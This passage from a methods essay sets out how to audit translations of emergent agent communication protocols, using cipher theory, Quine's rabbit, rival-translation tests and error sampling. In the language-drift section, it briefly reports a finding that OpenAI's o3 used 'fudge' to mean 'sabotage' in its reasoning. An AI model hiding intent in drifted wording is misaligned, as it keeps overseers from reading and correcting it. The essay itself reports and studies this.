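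Before relying on the judge for translations, an investigator should check that it can order real English dialogues from a similar task. In the trial on correct English, GPT-3.5 identified the original order of Wikipedia paragraphs only 61 percent of the time, and the researchers excluded another model because it almost always chose whichever version came first. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) damaged translated documents in several ways, including by shuffling sentences, and concluded that none of the eight automatic scores they tried truly captured a document's coherence. Scores that relied on language models failed on all but short passages. Those scores rated each version separately, which may be harder than comparing two versions side by side.

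### What the shuffle test misses

Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that the test works only if the messages can be divided into segments that can be translated separately. They also point out that a bad translator can get a perfect score. If every segment began with a number and the numbers increased, a translator could translate only the numbers and the judge could still find the right order. They say that anyone who looked at the translations would notice this.

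Other failures are harder to notice. A translator might detect only that the messages are a question, an answer and an acknowledgement, in that order, and write "Which one is it?", "That one" and "Thanks, I'll take it". These lines follow a sensible order but don't identify the target. A translator could also swap "red" and "blue" throughout the earlier dialogue without changing the loss, because the question, the answer and the choice would still fit together.

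Even a perfect translator can fail the test if the order of the messages doesn't matter. In the running example, the program draws each target independently, so a series of messages might read "probably red, probably blue, probably red". No order makes more sense than another, so even the best translation will have a loss of about 0.5. Paradise and colleagues limit their claim to sufficiently complex languages. Before using the test on a protocol, the investigator should check that message order matters, for example by measuring whether one message helps to predict the next.

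### Observation or interaction

Paradise and colleagues argue for observation partly because playback can do harm. In one study they cite, playing predator sounds to song sparrows reduced their offspring by about 40 percent.

They also compare budgets. Suppose researchers could afford n experiments, and one observation costs ε times as much as one experiment. By spending only 1/c of the budget, they can collect m = n/(εc) observations. They then take a family F of candidate translators and choose the one with the lowest average loss on those observations. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

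loss of the chosen translator ≤ lowest loss in F + √( 2 · ln(100 · |F|) / m )

where |F| is the number of candidates. The proof relies on the fact that an average over many independent observations is unlikely to be far from the true value. With enough observations, the measured losses of the chosen translator and the best one are both close to their true losses. The chosen one had the lowest measured loss, so its true loss can exceed the best one's by no more than the sum of the two errors. Experiments can't find anything better than the best translator in F, so this also limits how much they could have helped.

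For example, suppose the budget allows 1,000 experiments, each observation uses a thousandth as much of it as an experiment, and there are a million candidates. A tenth of the budget allows 100,000 observations, and the margin is √(2 × 18.4 / 100,000), or about 0.02.

This assumes that the family is finite and includes a good translator. It also assumes that the researchers can calculate the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from what they observe, and that a low loss means a good translation. The observations must be independent and typical of the messages the translator will later be used to translate.

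The paper names four cases in which interaction may be especially useful:

- **Computational complexity.** The theorem assumes that someone can find the best of the million candidates, which may take too much computation. Experiments might shorten the search.
- **Fine distinctions.** To find the temperature at which "cold" becomes "warm", someone who can choose which temperatures to ask about halves the remaining range each time. Ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original. With random examples, it takes about a thousand to reach a similar error rate.
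- **Unusual content.** Recordings of quiet days contain few alarm calls.
- **Counterfactuals.** A log shows what the receiver did, but not what it would have done after a different message.

The budget argument is much weaker for agents, because rerunning them may take no more resources than logging another game. If ε is 1 in the example, a tenth of the budget covers only 100 observations and the margin grows to 0.61, which is too wide to be useful. Investigators who can rerun the agents should therefore do so. The shuffle test is more valuable for an archive of conversations whose agents no longer exist, or as a quick way to discard poor translators before more careful tests.

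## Ask whether another translation fits equally well

Without the logged situations, the messages in the running example can't show whether K means "red" or "blue". They don't rule out shapes either. Half the objects are circles and half are squares, so "circle" is also consistent with the messages.

Knowing how common each feature is in the agents' world can help the investigator choose between translations that fit equally well. If 70 percent of the objects are red and the shapes stay balanced, the sender uses K in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of games. An equally reliable word for "blue" would appear in 34 percent, and a word for a shape in 50 percent. The chance of a word for a shape appearing at least 66 times in 100 messages is about one in a thousand. But the investigator can't get the 70 percent figure from the messages, and any other feature that 70 percent of targets have,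 such as being on the left, would explain K's frequency just as well as "red".

### How much text settles a reading

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how long a coded message must be before it is likely to have only one solution. He called this length the unicity distance:

U = H / R

H is the uncertainty of the key in bits, which is log₂ of the number of possible keys if all are equally likely. R is the redundancy of the original language in bits per sign.

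In a letter-substitution puzzle, the key is a list of which letter replaces which, and there are 26! ≈ 2^88.4 possible keys. A letter picked at random from 26 would convey log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but English letters convey much less because readers can guess many of them. If they convey 1.5 bits each, the redundancy is 3.2 bits per letter. A wrong key turns the message into more or less random letters, and the chance that n random letters form sensible English is about 2^(−3.2n). The expected number of sensible but wrong solutions is therefore 2^(88.4 − 3.2n), which falls to 1 at 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters. In practice, a puzzle of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while a puzzle of 20 letters usually has several that are easy to find.

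In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro uses a redundancy (R) of 3.53 bits per letter and gets a unicity distance of 25 letters. One wrong solution is still likely at that length, so he recommends a safety margin of 20/R letters, which brings the total to about 31.

For a protocol with 64 symbols and 64 concepts, one for each symbol, the key is the dictionary. There are 64! possible dictionaries, so H is about 296 bits. The amount of text needed then depends on the redundancy:

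| Redundancy per symbol | Symbols needed | Six-symbol messages needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bits | 148 | 25 |
| 0.5 bits | 592 | 99 |
| 0.01 bits | 29,600 | about 4,900 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The last row can apply to agents, because experimenters often draw targets at random with every combination equally likely, and a sender that reports them efficiently then produces messages with little or no pattern. In the balanced running example, R is 0. With 70 percent red objects, R is 1 − 0.925 = 0.075 bits per message. Choosing between "red" and "blue" for K takes 1 bit, so U is about 13 messages. In about 11 percent of samples of that size, M would be the more common message and the investigator would choose wrongly, so the unicity distance is better treated as a minimum.

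Redundancy also helps only if the investigator knows what pattern to expect in the meanings. People who solve letter puzzles know which letters are common in English. If symbol 53 often repeats but nobody knows which concept the agents would need to repeat, the repetition doesn't show what the symbol means.

Anchors reduce H. If the investigator knows what ten of the 64 symbols mean, 54! dictionaries are left and H falls to 237 bits. If the investigator knows all 64, H is 0 and the protocol needs no redundancy. Looser rules increase H. If several symbols may share a concept, there are 64⁶⁴ dictionaries and H rises to 384 bits.

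### The Friedmans and the Shakespeare ciphers

A translator with enough freedom can find a sensible reading in anything. The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman learned this early in their careers while working with Elizabeth Wells Gallup, a teacher who believed that Francis Bacon had hidden messages in Shakespeare's plays. *How to Make Anything Signify Anything* (Sherman, 2010) explains the cipher she believed he used. Bacon wrote each letter as a group of five a's and b's, so that A is aaaaa and B is aaaab. Anything that comes in two forms can supply the a's and b's. In 1918 William Friedman posed a group of army officers and colleagues for a photograph in which the people facing the camera were a's and those looking away were b's. The group spelled "Knowledge is power", but was four people short of completing the last letter.

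The type Gallup studied was a haphazard mixture, and experts the Friedmans consulted could seldom sort it into two clear kinds. Gallup thought the printers had used one typeface for the a's and another for the b's. Suppose that only the first letter of a five-letter group is clear, and it is an a. The group can then stand for any of sixteen letters, from A to Q (I and J share a group). Sixteen choices give the reader 4 bits of freedom per letter, more than the 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter in English. If every group were like this, a longer text would allow more sensible messages instead of fewer. Gallup may have been sincere, but none of her assistants could reproduce her readings.

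The Friedmans published their verdict on Gallup and similar claimants in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* lists their criteria for a valid solution:

- The message must make sense and be grammatical in the language its author is supposed to have used.
- It need not be true.
- The key must be unambiguous.
- Anyone who knows the rules must be able to apply them precisely, without making exceptions.

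Two people working separately should get the same message. The Friedmans produced rival solutions. In one, they applied a claimant's method to a page of *Julius Caesar* from a school edition and extracted a message naming Theodore Roosevelt as the author.

*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* applies the criteria to an Italian book of 1499, the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*. The large initials of its chapters, taken in order, spell a 38-letter Latin sentence about Brother Francesco Colonna's love for Polia. The page calculates the odds against getting exactly these letters by accident, which overstates the evidence because many other sentences would have impressed readers just as much. The evidence is still overwhelming. If Latin is about as redundant as English, 38 random letters have roughly one chance in 2¹²² of forming a sensible sentence (38 letters × 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter ≈ 122 bits).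 Trying a million rules for picking letters would raise that only to about one chance in 2¹⁰².

A claim can also fail because the same method works on texts that can't contain the message. Shapiro describes a scholar who searched the more than 2,100 lines of Shakespeare's sonnets and found three that each contain the letters of "Wriothesley", a possible dedicatee, twice. The scholar found such lines about equally often in sonnets by other poets, but kept his theory.

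A dictionary that gives each symbol in an agent protocol one concept is harder to check than the key to a letter cipher, because it works like a code. Láng (2025), in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, contrasts ciphers, which replace letters, with codes, which replace whole words. Anyone can test a cipher key on another passage, because the same letters recur. Confirming a code depends much more on context, and one or two symbols often remain unsolved. If symbol 41 occurs only twice in the log, success with the other 63 symbols is little evidence for its entry, and the investigator should mark it as unsettled.

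The Friedmans' criteria also rule out giving each symbol two meanings and picking whichever suits the sentence. This adds 1 bit of freedom per symbol. If the redundancy is only 0.5 bits per symbol, no amount of text will lead to a unique reading. A symbol may have two meanings if the translator fixes a rule in advance for when each applies.

### What a prior over translations can do

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, investigate when messages alone could be enough. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of sperm whales, and count an error whenever a translator's output differs from hers. Given m messages x₁, …, xₘ and a family F of candidate translators, they choose the translator f that minimizes

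Σ log( 1 / ρ( f(xᵢ) ) ), summed from i = 1 to m

Here ρ is the prior, the probability of each English text as a translation before anyone looks at the messages. The chosen translator produces the most plausible output as a whole. Ordinary English would be a poor prior for whale messages because it covers topics whales don't discuss, such as smartphones. A large language model given a description of the speakers might provide a better one.

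They illustrate this with probabilities from GPT-3. Two opening remarks, one about returning from a reef and one about returning from an ocean basin, each have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. When a second remark about seeing many sea turtles at the reef is added to each, the first text has a probability of about 10⁻²² and the second about 10⁻²⁶. A translator that wrote "basin" both times would be consistent, but its text would still have a probability of only about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because turtles don't live in deep ocean basins. To stay plausible, it would have to mistranslate "turtle" too, and then other words.

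Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two simplified models of language. In the knowledge graph model, each sentence links two things, as in "sharks eat salmon". Their example has four English sentences (sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, herring eat small crustaceans) and three Welsh ones:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it should mean "eat". In the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark", which makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring". Without the first Welsh sentence, another translation would fit equally well, with *siarc* as "salmon", *eog* as "herring" and *bennog* as "crustaceans".

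Suppose the source language has r things to talk about and English has n. Let d be the average number of links per thing in English, and let α measure how far the two languages agree about the links, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √( r · log n / m )

More messages shrink the second term, but only richer links or more agreement can shrink the first. The proof's constants are also large. For 64 concepts on each side, with half of all possible links present and complete agreement, the full theorem gives an upper limit of about 34 on the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what helps translation than for estimating how much data a protocol needs.

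The common nonsense model assumes no structure in the source language. Instead, a random share α of all texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A translator that turns a real message into nonsense must be wrong. If a bad translator gets a share ε of messages wrong, each message exposes it with a probability of about αε, so it survives m messages with a probability of about e^(−αεm). Among |F| candidates, bad ones are likely to survive until ε falls to about ln|F| / (αm). This is much like Shannon's calculation, with ln|F| as the uncertainty of the key. The theorem itself gives an error of at most a constant times

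ln|F| / ( α · min(m, N) )

where N is the number of different texts in the source language. For the 64! dictionaries and α = 0.1, the full version guarantees an error rate below 10 percent after about 127,000 messages, provided the protocol has about 2 million different ones.

An agent protocol can violate the assumptions in several ways:

- The family F must contain the correct translator. It won't if a symbol means "the more animal-like of the two" and every candidate gives it a single English noun.
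- The main theorems cover only translators that never give two messages the same English. Kottur and colleagues' codebook had two codes for a filled red triangle.
- The prior must not rule out correct translations. A prior based on captions could give almost no probability to "large, seen from the left, dark background".
- The two languages must have something in common. If the program draws colours and shapes at random, no combination is nonsense, and exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout leaves every text as plausible as before. (A round trip can't detect that exchange either.)

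Like Paradise and colleagues' theorem about observation, these leave out the computation needed to find the best translator.

### Quine's rabbit

Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had made a stronger claim in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" fit equally well, because both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to one points to the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to identify the speaker's phrase for "is the same as", and a rival linguist could translate that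 phrase as "belongs to the same animal as".

Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with each other. He thought there would then be no fact about which manual was right, so more observation could not settle the question.

Gareth Evans replied in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that a translation should explain how speakers combine words. Suppose they accept "white gavagai" for a white rabbit but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", the white foot should count as a white gavagai. A defender of that reading can translate "white" as "part of a white animal", but then has to adjust the other adjectives too. "Rabbit" explains the same usage without these adjustments. I think this is a good reason to prefer "rabbit", though Quine's supporters can answer that a translation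 manual isn't the only correct one just because it is simpler.

Experiments on agents can remove the part of the problem that comes from missing evidence:

| Rival to "K means red" | Why the log may not exclude it | Situation that separates the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Blue" | The log contains only messages | Any target whose colour is known |
| "Circle" | All the red objects were circles | A blue circle |
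| "Redder than the distractor" | The distractor always had the other colour | Two red objects |
| "Pick the red one" | The receiver always earned its reward by picking the target | A reward for avoiding the target |
| "Part of a red object" | Every red object has red parts | None in this game |

The fourth row concerns whether K is a report ("the target is probably red") or an instruction ("pick the red one"). If the receiver now earns a point for avoiding the target, and knows this, it should pick the blue object if K is a report, while an obedient receiver would still pick red if K is an instruction. Like the test with changed stakes, this could work on a language model but not on a small network, which would go on picking red either way. For such a network, I doubt there is anything more to discover about which of the two K is.

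No experiment in the game can rule out the last rival translation, but under the belief criterion this doesn't matter. "A red object" and "part of a red object" give a listener the same probabilities for the four possible targets, so the divergence between them is 0. The difference would matter if the agents moved to a task in which they handled loose parts, and the investigator could then test which translation fits.

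### Build the best rival and test it

The investigator should try to construct a rival translation. One way is to swap the meanings of messages that occur about equally often. Another is to replace a concept with whatever correlated most closely with it in the log, including features of the distractor. For a large protocol, the investigator can train a second translator to fit the log as well as possible while disagreeing with the first. The rival must follow the same rules as the original, with a fixed glossary and no more exceptions. It should also score nearly as well on the existing evidence, because a rival that fits badly is too easy to rule out.

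The next step is to find a situation where the two translations predict different messages. Suppose the sender sees both objects, and in every logged game one was red and the other blue. "Red" and "redder than the distractor" then make identical predictions as translations of K, and more games of the same kind would not show which is right. The investigator can instead show the sender two red objects and make the paler one the target. The sender should use K with a probability of 0.9 if it means "red" and 0.1 if it means "redder than the distractor".

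Each K in this situation multiplies the odds for "red" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each M divides them by 9. If the two translations start out equally likely and the sender uses K in three such games, the odds for "red" become 9³ = 729 to 1. The games should use different pairs of objects so that they count as separate observations. If K and M turn up about equally often, neither translation predicts the sender's behaviour, and the investigator needs a third.

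The investigator then looks for a new rival to the winning translation. If two translations remain and no situation the agents could encounter would distinguish them, the investigator should publish both.

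## Set the limits of the verdict and repeat the checks when agents change

A translation can do better than every alternative the investigator thinks of and still be wrong about the next message. The sample may have missed a rare message type, or the agents may have changed since the audit. A published verdict should let readers tell whether it covers the message they want to read.

### What to report

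The report should state which agents the investigator tested and which saved version of each. For language models, the version includes their instructions and any notes or history they carry from one game to the next. The report should also describe the task, how often each situation occurred, the limits on message length, how the investigator sampled messages, and the criterion for a faithful translation. It should list the checks that nobody ran, because readers may otherwise assume the audit covered everything.

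A translation needs a separate error rate for each kind of claim it makes, such as colours, numbers and names, rather than one overall rate, because some kinds may be more reliable than others. Readers can then see which parts to trust. Errors also accumulate across a sentence. If a sentence makes five claims, each right 95 percent of the time and with unrelated errors, the whole sentence is right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

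The report should also state what share of messages the translator declined to translate. Suppose one translator attempts every message and gets 90 percent right, while another declines 40 percent of messages and gets 97 percent of the rest right. The second has a higher score on the messages it attempts, but it correctly translates only 58 percent of all messages. The first may do just as well on the messages the second attempted, since those may be easier. A fair comparison of their accuracy uses only messages that both translated.

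Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, combine these two requirements in a test of whether two agents use a term the same way. Both agents judge whether the term applies to each event in a series. The term passes if both give definite answers often enough and the upper confidence limit on their rate of contradiction is below a chosen threshold. The researchers suggest thresholds of 2 to 5 percent where safety is critical and 10 to 20 percent for exploratory work. They tried the test on two small language models that they had trained to moderate content differently. Only two of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Using only those two cut disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 percent.

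This test measures agreement between agents, and they could agree to call harmful posts "benign". But an investigator can apply the same rule to a translation by comparing its claims with logged situations. By the test's formula, a term with no contradictions needs 52 comparisons to pass at a 5 percent threshold and 133 at 2 percent, so rare terms can fail for lack of evidence. Two agents may also agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", so combinations of terms that pass need their own test.

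### Four verdicts

I suggest four verdicts instead of a single pass or fail:

| Verdict | What readers can rely on | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure found | The messages follow a pattern, but its meaning is open | The pattern disappears when the investigator randomizes the messages |
| Topic recovered | The broad subject of a message | Judges who read the English can pick the true situation from unrelated ones, and do worse with translations of other messages or with the context alone |
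| Details reliable | Named kinds of claim, up to a stated error rate | Fresh anchors with alternatives that differ in one detail, an error limit for each kind of claim, and a test against the best rival translation |
| Receiver's response predicted | What the receiver will do in the situations tested | Written predictions that hold when the investigator edits messages, and that beat the best guess without the translation |

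A translation can predict the receiver's response without having reliable details. For example, translating K as "a red circle" would predict the response if the receiver only had to choose between colours, even if "circle" was unreliable. If the receiver ignores the message, a translation with reliable details can still fail to predict the response. Denamganaï's results for natural language autoencoders would justify "topic recovered" but not "details reliable", because the descriptions identified conversations well but did little to help judges reject false details.

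Readability isn't one of the verdicts. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers don't agree on how to define it. Some define it by whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning, and others by whether a weaker checker can use that reasoning to reject bad answers. Reasoning can also be coherent from line to line but skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

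### Rare messages

Suppose an investigator checks 300 random messages and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. The investigator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons the general rule that after n cases without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. The rule works for n above 30.

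The 1 percent limit applies to the traffic as a whole. A message type that occurs once in 1,000 messages has a 26 percent chance of appearing in the sample of 300 (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), so a translator could get every such message wrong and still pass about three times in four. The investigator would need about 3,000 random messages for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of that type, and about 300,000 to collect the 300 needed for a 1 percent limit on that type alone.

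Sampling each type of message separately takes much less work. The investigator should sort messages by their original form or by the logged situation, because sorting by the English translation would put a mistranslated "stop" among the routine reports. The investigator can also use the log to find the messages that matter most, such as those after which an agent spent money or deleted files.

Suppose that an error in a "stop" command costs as much as 1,000 errors in routine reports, and that the investigator can afford 300 checks:

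| | Routine reports | "Stop" commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of messages | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Cost of one error | 1 | 1,000 |
| Checks in a typical random sample | 300 | 0 |
| Upper limit on the error rate, if no errors turn up | 1% | 100% |
| Checks if the investigator divides them equally | 150 | 150 |
| Upper limit on the error rate, if no errors turn up | 2% | 2% |

With the random sample, errors could cost as much as 1,010 per 1,000 messages. With equal numbers of checks for each type, the maximum falls to 40. It is lowest when the number of checks for each type is proportional to √(share × cost). Each limit on the error rate holds with 95 percent confidence by itself. For 95 percent confidence in both together, the investigator should use 3.7/n, which raises each limit to about 2.5 percent.

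Some message types won't be in the log. A standard estimate of their share of future traffic is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of messages in the log. If 12 types occur once each in a log of 3,000 messages, the estimate is that about 0.4 percent of future messages will be of types the log doesn't contain. The translator should decline to translate those messages.

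### Familiar words with new uses

Agents that start with English can change how they use it. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) describes language drift as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that first learn from human text and then train only to complete a task.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on 5,808 negotiations in which people divided up books, hats and balls, then had the agents practise on each other. When both agents kept learning, their messages moved away from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed and regularly retrained the other on human dialogues. The Independent printed a sample of the drifted messages, which included "balls have zero to me to me to me". The sample doesn't show that the repetitions meant anything, although The Independent described it as a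 language that the agents understood, and Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, also refers to the agents developing their own language.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, saw similar repetition and had a simpler explanation, which was that nothing in the training rewarded the sender for ending a message. Their experiment measured drift directly. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The sender's reward depended on how probable the receiver found the correct German. The researchers scored both steps with BLEU, the word-overlap measure:

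| Training | German score | English score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on the captions | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both learn | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 26.88 | 21.63 |
| Both learn, with rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 27.87 | 23.65 |

When both agents learned without extra rewards, the German output improved while the English score fell by more than half. In one such pair, the sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child". In the printed example, the receiver still produced the German for "child", though an English reader would have pictured someone quite different.

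Checking fluency would not reliably catch this. When agents had only the reward for likely English, their messages were scored as slightly more natural by a language model than those of agents that also had the picture reward, but they had drifted further from the correct English.

Similar changes have since appeared in the written reasoning of large language models. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schoen and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage". Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested whether reinforcement learning causes drift. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either to imitate written solutions or with rewards for correct final answers. They then had other models predict each solution's answer from its opening part, without the question.

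Solutions by the Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow after training with rewards than after imitation. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. One Llama solution gave $100 as "the total cost of the dog" when it was the price of grooming the dog, but still reached the right answer. Llama and Gemma models from other reward-trained runs also had trouble following the solutions, which suggests that each run drifted in its own way and that a model from another run may be a poor translator.

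Sullivan and Koller also prove that imitation puts an upper limit on drift, whereas rewarding only the final answer does not. The proof shows that drift can happen without loss of reward, but not that it usually will. Their experiment tested reasoning rather than messages between agents, using one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Evidence about current models is mixed. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", the compressed English of coding agents, which relies on terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". This style is hard to read, but that doesn't show that the words have changed meaning or that reinforcement learning caused it. A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online discussion, argues that newer reasoning models show less of o3's strange wording, or none, and that developers have reason to discourage it if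 plain English is more efficient.

### When to check again

Any of these changes should trigger a new check:

| Change | What to repeat first |
| --- | --- |
| Further training, including an update by a model's provider | Anchors for the sender and message edits for the receiver |
| A new partner | Message edits for a new receiver, or anchors for a new sender |
| A new task, or new wording of the instructions | Anchors from the new situations and predictions of the receiver's actions |
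| A changed channel, such as a tighter length limit | The search for units, then anchors |
| New notes or a long shared history | Anchors from recent games |

Schoenegger and colleagues simulated leaving an old verdict in force. After one agent changed its use of a term, disagreement on the approved terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. Retesting removed the changed term and brought disagreement back to about 2 percent.

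Language models can change a code without further training. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had pairs of them invent codes for eight objects over 200 rounds. Some senders that kept notes reassigned a code to another object partway through. In one setting, average success fell from 77 percent in rounds 101 to 150 to 65 percent in rounds 151 to 200. The researchers suspect the reassignments caused the drop, but they ran only three pairs in that setting and the results varied widely.

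A signal that works with one partner may fail with another. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the sender sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and the receiver must guess the animal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light for a cat, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Several models changed their behaviour when the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game's description into German, though the rewards were the same.

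A code can keep working when a new partner joins. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers could learn one by watching earlier rounds, even if they were weaker models that had failed to invent one themselves. The channel also mattered in these experiments. Agents with room for 2,000 characters kept to English, while agents with 150 often developed shorter codes if they could confer between rounds.

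For a quick recheck, the investigator can show the sender the saved situations again. If the sender used K for 90 of 100 red objects before further training, a drop to 70 would be too large to attribute to chance, but a drop to 85 would not. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop, the investigator would need about 680 red objects before the training and 680 after. Counting messages in ordinary traffic cannot replace this check, because the counts could stay the same even if K and M swapped meanings.

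### An audit of the running example

All the numbers in this audit are invented. The translator is a language model that writes a sentence for each message, usually "probably red" for K and "probably blue" for M. Suppose the sender also uses a third message, X, about once in 1,000 games. The investigator has saved both agents and the translator, and tests them on fresh games in which the four objects are equally common.

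| Test | Invented result | Verdict it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the sender each object 100 times | K for 91 red circles, 89 red squares, 10 blue circles and 11 blue squares | Structure found: the choice of message depends on colour, with no sign that it depends on shape |
| A judge reads the English and chooses between two objects that differ in colour and shape | 181 of 200 right, compared with 99 of 200 using translations from other games | Topic recovered |
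| The same, with objects that differ only in colour | 179 of 200 right; a perfect translation would average 180 | Details reliable for colour, if the next three tests also succeed |
| Look for a shape or the wrong colour in 300 random translations | None found | Fewer than about 1% of translations contain such an error |
| Count the colours that go with K in 2,000 games | Red in 905 of 1,004 cases, or 88 to 92% after allowing for chance | "Probably red" fits better than "red", which implies 95% in this game |
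| Show the sender two red objects, with the paler one as target | K in 45 of 50 games | K doesn't mean "redder than the distractor" |
| Replace K with M and offer a red and a blue object | The receiver switches to blue in 100 of 100 games, and in none when K stays | Receiver's response predicted for colour choices |
| Send K and offer a red circle and a red square | The receiver picks the circle in 52 of 100 games | No sign that the receiver infers a shape from K |
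| Search the 2,000 games for X | Two cases, both declined by the translator | None for X |
| Repeat the tests after further training, with a new partner or on a new task | Not run | None beyond these agents and this task |

The investigator can report that K means "probably red" and M means "probably blue" for this saved pair of agents in this game. The report should add that the translator left 0.1 percent of messages untranslated, all of them X. To learn what X means, the investigator could rerun the sender many times in the two situations where it occurred, changing one feature at a time. Until then, the translation should leave X as it is.
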